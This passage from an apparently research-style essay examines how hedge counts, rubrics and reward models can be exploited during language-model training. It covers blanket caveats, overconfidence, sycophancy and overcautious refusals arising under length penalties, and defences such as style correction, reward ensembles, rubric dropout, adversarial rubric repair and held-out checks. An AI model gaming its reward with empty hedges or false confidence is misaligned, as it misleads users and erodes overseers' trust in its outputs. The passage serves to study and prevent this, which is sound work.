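The methods from biomedical text are most useful for identifying a hedge's scope. Under the BioScope rules, the scope of "probably" in the specific hedge is "probably in 1934", and the scope of "not sure" is "not sure of the exact year". Removing these two phrases leaves "The lighthouse switched to electric light in the mid-1930s", which is the part the model has good reason to state firmly.

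In the blanket hedge, the scope of "can" is "can vary". Removing that phrase leaves the sentence about 1934 unchanged, which correctly shows that the answer states the date without qualification. A program that marks scope could therefore distinguish the two answers, whereas counting hedge words gives one or two for each.

Finding the scope is much harder than finding the cue. The best team in the competition got both exactly right for little more than half of the cues. Farkas and colleagues call this standard very strict, because an extra bracket or citation counted as an error. The teams also worked on single sentences. A model can put a doubt about its first sentence at the end of its fourth paragraph, and rules based on the grammar of one sentence would not connect the two.

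Scope also can't expose a model that writes "probably" in front of every claim, since each hedge is then attached to a definite claim.

### Whether hedges follow errors

To test whether hedging tracks uncertainty, researchers need to know which answers are right. In Zhou's experiment, 32% of the responses with hedges were correct, compared with 53% of those with strengtheners. Counting hedges would therefore have given some information about whether a response was correct.

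The amount of value is less clear. Zhou and colleagues report that 20% of responses had a strengthener, 14% had a hedge, and 17% of wrong responses had a strengthener. These figures imply that roughly 17% of wrong responses and 10% of right ones had a hedge. Wrong responses were therefore about as likely to have a strengthener as a hedge, and most had neither.

These figures also come mostly from prompts that asked the models to say how certain they were, which they seldom did on their own. A low count in ordinary use may mean only that nobody asked, and the model could still know which of its answers are doubtful.

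Hedging also varies for reasons other than doubt. The scientists Hyland studied hedged partly to leave room for readers to disagree. A company may tell its model to be polite or to recommend professional advice. If these instructions change between two versions of a model, the hedge count can rise while the model's knowledge and error rate stay the same.

### When writers know the list

Loughran and McDonald foresaw in 2011 that managers who knew which words lowered their share price would avoid those words. They therefore preferred a long list, which is harder to avoid, to a short one with only the most influential words. Their list of negative words has 2,337 entries.

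Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, tested whether managers did this anyway. Investors were increasingly using software to read company filings, and much of that software used the Loughran-McDonald lists. A National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), reports that machine downloads rose from 39% of all downloads of these filings in 2003 to 78% in 2016. Cao and colleagues counted a download as a machine download if it came from a known web crawler or from an internet address that had downloaded more than 50 companies' filings in one day.

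They used about 360,000 annual and quarterly reports from 2003 to 2016. Judging by downloads of their earlier filings, some companies could expect many machine readers and others few. The two groups changed their wording in parallel until the lists appeared in 2011. Afterwards, the companies with many machine readers used fewer of the listed negative words than the others. For each additional standard deviation of machine readership, the share of such words dropped by about a further 0.1 percentage points, or roughly 5% of the average. "Restatement", "misstatement" and "declined" were among the words whose use fell most.

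If these companies had just been reporting better news, words from the Harvard list should also have become rarer, but they did not.

After 2011, companies with many machine readers also cut back on expressions of doubt and confidence, relative to other companies. They used fewer of the listed uncertain words, weak modal words such as "might" and strong modal words such as "must", as one would expect from writers avoiding whatever the 2011 paper had linked to poor returns. Anyone using the uncertainty list to measure how unsure managers were would have found less doubt, although the companies' prospects may have been as uncertain as before.

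This evidence is good but not conclusive. The researchers could not observe why managers chose their words, and companies with many machine readers differ from others in many ways. Cao and colleagues treat the paper's publication date as nearly random, but they also report that the paper had been publicly available since 2009. Reassuringly, a later version of their study found the same pattern around the 2018 release of BERT, a language model. The effect was also stronger among companies that had more to gain, such as those in need of outside financing, or less to fear from lawsuits.

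Managers even seem to have adapted to software that analyses voices. Cao and colleagues write in a shorter account that managers with more machine readers sounded more positive and excited in conference calls.

Training puts a model under much more pressure than these companies faced. A company publishes four such reports a year, its lawyers check them, and misleading statements can end in court. A model in reinforcement learning gets a score for every answer it writes and faces no lawsuits. If wording shifted by 5% under the weaker incentive, a score based on a public or predictable word list would probably shift a model's wording much further. A longer list makes the listed words harder to avoid, but it would not help if the score rewards hedges, because a model could earn points by using just one word from the list.

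### Monitoring and reward

Whether a borrowed measure is good enough depends largely on how a developer uses the result. To monitor a model, she could ask each new version the same 10,000 questions and count the hedges with the same list. If the list wrongly counts "can" as a hedge in both versions, much of that error cancels out when she compares them. If the count changed suddenly, she could read some of the answers to see whether the model had lost useful warnings or had only stopped offering to suggest places to visit. Zhou and colleagues used their list this way to compare versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 before and after training on human feedback.

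Counting hedges separately for right and wrong answers makes monitoring more informative. In Zhou's data, the two rates were 17% and 10%, a difference of about 7 percentage points. If a model adds a blanket hedge to every answer, the total count rises but the difference falls to zero. The difference also falls to zero if the model drops all its hedges. The measure would therefore detect both failures, provided the developer knows which answers are right. It can still miss a model that hedges in the answers that need it but attaches the hedge to the wrong claims.

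A hedge count does not work as a reward, because adding points for hedges encourages caveats everywhere, and subtracting points penalises good hedges along with empty ones, as Moonshot's rules did. A readability formula would encourage short sentences and short words, which often help, but it would also reward replacing "anticoagulant" with "drug" where the patient needs to know what kind of drug it is.

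A developer who uses a hedge count only to evaluate models can end up optimizing for it by accident. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest hedge count. Training never rewarded hedging, but choosing among the versions is best-of-n selection with n = 20, and the chosen version may have scored highest because it adds empty caveats. This pressure is far weaker than that of reinforcement learning, but it grows if the developer also adjusts the training data whenever the count is lower than hoped. After that, the count is no longer an independent check on the model.

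## Ways to make the scores harder to exploit

If a developer suspects that a model is exploiting its score, they can correct the score, change the rubric behind it, or keep some measures out of training to see when the score stops working. Giving reward models counterexamples, using stronger judges and rewarding calibration each helped in some of the tests described so far. Other methods try to weaken a known bias without new labels or a better judge.

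### Correcting for length and style

Two public rankings of models began to correct for style in 2024: LMArena and AlpacaEval, which has an LLM judge compare each model's answers with those of a reference model. Both corrections add style to the formula that turns comparisons into strengths. In simplified form:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B) + γ × d)

Here s is a model's strength, d is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and γ is the effect of length on the choice. The ranking uses only s, so it estimates which model would win if both answers were equally long. LMArena's version also controls for headings, lists and bold type. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that controlling for length substantially changed LMArena's ranking. The paper still uses AlpacaEval's corrected win rate in its 2026 experiments.

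The correction removes the association between length and winning, whatever causes it. If longer answers win because they contain a warning that readers need, γ includes the warning's effect, and the correction removes that too. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study of two methods for removing length bias from reward models. Both methods more than doubled the failure rate on questions where people preferred the longer answer.

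A developer could include a count of hedges in d in the same way. Hedges would then no longer raise or lower a model's rank on average, but the formula would count the specific hedge about the lighthouse the same as the blanket one.

### Pessimistic rewards

A reward model's errors are often largest on unusual answers, where it has seen few comparisons. To detect such answers, developers can train several reward models and lower the reward where they disagree:

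pessimistic reward = average score − k × standard deviation of the scores

Suppose four reward models each give an ordinary answer 2 points, but give an answer with a strange layout 5, 1, 1 and 1. Both answers average 2. If the final score is the average minus k standard deviations, with k = 1, the ordinary answer keeps its 2 points and the strange one drops to 0.27. A policy therefore gains little from a feature that only one of the models overrates.

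This does not help with errors that the models share, such as the bias against hedges that Fein and colleagues found in all five of their models. If four models all give the plain statement 2 points and the specific hedge 1.5, they agree, so the formula changes nothing. *Rubric Dropout* cites a 2024 paper whose title states that ensembles of reward models "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. Ensembles also cost more, since developers have to train and run every model in them.

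### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (August 2026) applies a similar idea to rubrics without any extra models. At each training step, the method removes a random share of the criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three. It scores all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies one criterion then earns points only in some steps.

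The researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much as the training judge, also graded each model's answers to questions from the HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA benchmarks. Its scores were not used in the reward. The table gives the average of these scores late in training, from step 400 to step 600.

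| Model size | HealthBench-Hard: no dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | ResearchQA: no dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The largest gains are 3 percentage points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 on ResearchQA. The 3-point gain comes from the 4-billion-parameter model with half the criteria dropped, the only one of these settings that the researchers ran twice. It is doubtful because the second run, with the same settings, averaged 23.1, about the same as with no dropout. The two runs therefore differed by more than any gain on that benchmark. The 7-point gain is harder to attribute to luck, although it also comes from comparing single runs.

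Dropout mostly slows the decline that follows the best score. Without it, the largest model peaked at 67.5 on ResearchQA near step 200, then lost 21.5 points by step 600. With half the criteria dropped, it peaked at 69.8 and lost 16.4 points by step 600, ending at about 53. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would therefore have produced a much better model than training with dropout to step 600. Dropping too many criteria also hurts, and with 60% dropped, the HealthBench-Hard score was half a point lower than without dropout.

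Some of the improvement was in nuance. At step 600, the largest model met 64.8% of the ResearchQA criteria about limitations, according to the stronger judge, when half the criteria had been dropped during training, compared with 52.4% without dropout. The 4-billion-parameter model showed no such gain.

Dropout cannot fix a criterion that rewards the wrong thing. The researchers show that, before a final rescaling, it multiplies the average advantage of every answer by the same factor. It also adds noise, most of it to answers whose advantage depends on a single criterion. If a criterion asks for a caveat, a blanket hedge earns the point whenever that criterion is active and loses nothing when it is not. The model may learn to hedge more slowly, but training still rewards it for hedging.

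Rubrics also contain overlapping criteria. If three criteria require the same caveat in different words, and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore tested a version that groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a whole. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and model size. However, the 2.8-point gain comes from the setting with repeated runs, and in the other pair of runs there, ordinary dropout scored 1.1 points higher.

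### Attacking a rubric before training

Developers can also look for a rubric's loopholes before a policy finds them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe a method, RubricArmor, in which language models alternately attack and repair a rubric:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should satisfy every criterion despite having a serious defect.
2. A verifier checks that the answer really gets full marks, and a separate quality judge checks that the defect is real and substantially lowers the answer's quality.
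3. A repair model revises the rubric so that it catches the defect.
4. The verifier confirms that the answer now fails at least one criterion, and a reviewer checks that the other valid criteria have survived.

The cycle runs for at most seven rounds and ends early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. In one example, the original rubric checked only whether an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so an answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks. The repaired rubric also checks for that error.

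Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics written directly by a language model gave the better answer the higher score in 70.1% of pairs, averaged over nine test sets. The best competing method reached 74.0% and RubricArmor 77.1%. When the models still wrote and graded test answers but did not try to exploit the rubric, the figure was 72.8%, so the attacks themselves seem to matter. In reinforcement learning, the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings.

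The attacks cover only part of what a policy might do. An attack counts only if the answer gets full marks, but a policy can also gain by failing one important criterion and meeting several easy ones. The quality judge also has to recognise the defect. Suppose the attacker submits the blanket hedge about the lighthouse, and it gets full marks from a rubric that requires the year and an acknowledgement of uncertainty. The repair goes ahead only if the quality judge rates the empty caveat as a substantial defect. A judge that scores caveats favourably would reject the attack and leave the loophole open.

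### Where the optimisation goes next

A correction that closes one loophole can increase a model's incentive to exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (May 2026) names this effect and shows how it can arise even when the correction works as intended on the answers used to test it.

Suppose answers vary in length (L), hedging (H) and substance (Q), each measured in standard deviations from the starting model's average. The reward model's score is

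score = 0.5L − 0.3H + Q

and Q is the true quality. If the features follow a normal distribution, training with a KL penalty of strength τ shifts the average of each feature by

shift in feature j = (1/τ) × sum over all features k of (correlation of j with k) × (weight of k in the score)

Suppose answer length has a correlation of 0.4 with hedging and 0.2 with substance, hedging and substance are uncorrelated, and τ is 1. Training then shifts hedging by 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.3, or −0.1. The penalty on hedges alone would shift it by −0.3, but the reward for length offsets 0.2 of that because longer answers tend to contain more hedges.

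Now the developer removes the 0.5L term. Training shifts hedging by −0.3, three times as much as before, even though the weight on hedging has not changed. Substance rises by 1.0 instead of 1.1. The correction was meant to shorten answers, but it also made them less cautious and slightly worse.

Whether this happens depends on the correlations in the starting model's answers. The next table uses the same score and correction, and changes only those correlations.

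| Correlation of length with hedging | Correlation of length with substance | Effect of the correction on hedging | Effect on substance | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.1 | Success |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | Overcorrection |

The paper's main theorem has the same structure. Researchers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, most of them from other models. Across all four rows, the answers are the same, and so are their scores before the correction and their scores after it. Any benchmark computed from this set therefore gives the same result for all four outcomes, even if it also uses the true quality of every answer.

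This proves that the blind spot exists, but not how often it matters. In the example, a developer could predict the side effects by measuring the correlations in the starting model's answers. A second theorem states that developers can tell the four outcomes apart by comparing the other features and the true quality of answers from the policies trained with and without the correction. This is true almost by definition, since the researchers define the outcomes by changes in those features and in true quality. The comparison also requires a measure of true quality, which developers seldom have.

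### The experiments on length

To show the effect in real training, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a current open reward model and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. They repeated each setting with four random seeds, then tested the models on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

| | Before training | No length penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
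|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

The researchers argue that reward models favour confident answers, and that a length penalty discourages hedging because hedges take up space. Training then raises the reward by making answers more confident instead of longer. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage.

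It is less clear that the damage was mainly a shift towards confidence. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the growth in overconfidence came from the model being wrong more often. The researchers did not count hedges or refusals in the answers, or test whether the reward model in this experiment gives higher scores to answers that state more confidence. Ordinary training had lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, so there was little length bias to remove. The stronger penalty cut answers to well below their original length, which looks at least partly like overcorrection. Accuracy also varied widely across the four runs with that penalty, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 52%.

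The direction of such a shift is hard to predict. One length penalty apparently led to too much confidence. But the paper cites an earlier experiment by other researchers in which the reward hacking that remained under a length penalty took the form of overcautious refusals. They described this from examples and did not compare it with training without a penalty.

The same difficulty arises with sycophancy. In 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. In the training experiment, how often models gave in to a user's objections did not change significantly, although a length penalty might be expected to encourage agreement.

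Another experiment tested two published length corrections on five reward models, each used to choose the best of 64 answers. The first correction estimates the average score at each length and subtracts it. When answers to all questions were pooled, this reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n selection compares only answers to the same question, and among those the average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For one reward model the correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23, so the correction made it favor short answers more strongly than it had favored long ones.

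The mismatch can arise because some questions need longer answers than others, so a correction fitted to all questions together mixes differences between questions with differences between answers to the same question. The effects on quality were small in most cases. Corrected win rates stayed within 2 points of 50%, though accuracy on school mathematics fell by 3.6 points for one reward model.

The second correction, from *One Bias After Another* by some of the same researchers, removes the reward model's internal direction for length, as the paper also did for hedging. It finds that direction by comparing long and short answers to the same question. This brought the correlation within questions closer to zero for all five reward models on AlpacaEval's questions, and the win rate improved for four of them. Correcting a single feature can therefore help if developers fit the correction to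 the comparisons that selection will make. But the experiment did not measure whether the selected answers became more confident or more sycophantic. None of the 30 published corrections that the researchers surveyed came with all the evidence needed to rule out such a shift.

### Penalising hedges, or rewarding them

Hedging offers a policy several substitutes. Suppose a judge can check the year and scores right and wrong answers with the values from the lighthouse example, from 1 for confident and right to −1 for confident and wrong. A vague answer gets 0.1 because it is true but barely useful. The judge treats a blanket hedge like a plain statement, since both assert the date equally firmly. The developer then adds or subtracts 0.3 for any caveat at all. The best-scoring answer now depends on the model's chance of being right:

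| Adjustment | Low chance of being right | Medium chance | High chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 36%: vague answer | 36–78%: specific hedge | Above 78%: plain statement |
| 0.3 subtracted for any caveat | Below 55%: vague answer | No specific hedge at any level | Above 55%: plain statement |
| 0.3 added for any caveat | Below 36%: vague answer with a caveat | 36–78%: specific hedge | Above 78%: blanket hedge |

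The penalty removes disclaimers, as intended, but it also removes specific hedges. A model that is 50% sure of a date would give a vague answer, and one that is 60% sure would state the date as fact. A developer who counted only disclaimers would think the penalty had fully worked. The bonus keeps specific hedges where they are warranted but eliminates plain statements, so even a model that is certain of its answer would add a caveat.

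### A two-sided criterion

Both adjustments fail because they depend only on whether a caveat is present. A two-sided criterion could instead read: "The answer hedges a claim if claims like it are right less than 78% of the time, and only then. The hedge makes clear which claim is doubtful." The judge counts one fault for a doubtful claim without such a hedge, one for a caveat that does not mark a doubtful claim, and one for leaving out the year. Here is the result for the four lighthouse answers if the model is right about such dates 60% of the time, and if it is right 99% of the time:

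| Answer | Faults if right 60% of the time | Faults if right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | 1 | 0 |
| Specific hedge | 0 | 1 |
| Blanket hedge | 2 | 1 |
| Vague answer | 1 | 1 |

The right answer scores highest in each column, and the blanket hedge never does. But each answer is worded the same way in both columns, so a judge that sees only the text cannot tell which column applies. The criterion will reward specific hedges everywhere if the judge treats every date as doubtful, and penalize all hedges if it treats every date as known.

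To apply the criterion, the judge needs three things that are not in the answer. The first is how reliable the model is on claims like this one. Developers can estimate this from repeated samples, as in the lighthouse example, but estimates from small sets can be wrong. If the model gives 1934 in 60% of its answers, about one in six sets of ten samples will contain 1934 at least eight times. A judge that takes the rate of agreement in such a set as the model's reliability would treat a warranted hedge as needless.

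The judge also needs information about how serious an error would be, since the 78% threshold depends on that. Finally, it has to determine which claims each hedge covers, which is hard in a long answer.

The judge can make some mistakes without ruining the training. If it classifies both doubtful and well-known claims correctly more than half the time, and its mistakes are random, hedging in the right places still gets the highest score on average. Systematic mistakes are worse. A judge that classifies every date before 1950 as doubtful would teach the model to write that the Second World War "probably" began in 1939.

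The reliability estimate also becomes outdated if training makes the model's answers more consistent without making them more accurate. Developers would need to update the estimate during training, using questions with known answers, or the criterion would gradually start rewarding plain statements where the model should hedge.

### Measures kept out of training

A measure that plays no part in the reward can show when training on the reward has stopped improving the model. In *Rubric Dropout*, the stronger judge's score on the medical benchmark peaked at 31% around step 240, but the training judge's score kept rising long after that, to 72%. Without the stronger judge's scores, there would have been no reason to stop training at the peak.

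For hedging, a developer could set aside questions with known answers and track how much more often the model hedges when it is wrong than when it is right. The gap was about 7 percentage points in Zhou and colleagues' data. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers, the standard error of the gap is about 2 points, so the developer would probably notice if the gap disappeared. With 100 of each, the standard error is almost 5 points, and the developer could miss the change. The developer would also need to track the share of answers that avoid the question, because a model that becomes vague may hedge as often as before.

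*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends that developers track at least length, confidence and sycophancy whenever they correct a reward. It recommends measuring these on answers from a policy that has optimised the corrected reward, or on answers chosen by best-of-n, and repeating the test with at least two different starting models. According to the paper, even developers who do this can claim only that no substitution occurred among the features they measured.

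A second judge is a weaker safeguard than questions with known answers, because it may share the first judge's errors. *Rubric Dropout* correctly argues that a constant bias in the stronger judge could not make that judge's score fall while the other judge's score rises. But it also acknowledges that the stronger judge's errors might change as the policy's answers change.

The two-sided criterion and the held-out check need separate questions. If the developer uses the same questions to estimate the model's reliability for the judge and to check the result, a model that has learned to satisfy the judge on those questions may also score well on the check, even if it hedges poorly on others. Choosing the version with the best held-out score is also a form of best-of-n selection, so a second held-out set, used only once after that choice, gives a fairer estimate of how well the chosen version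 hedges.
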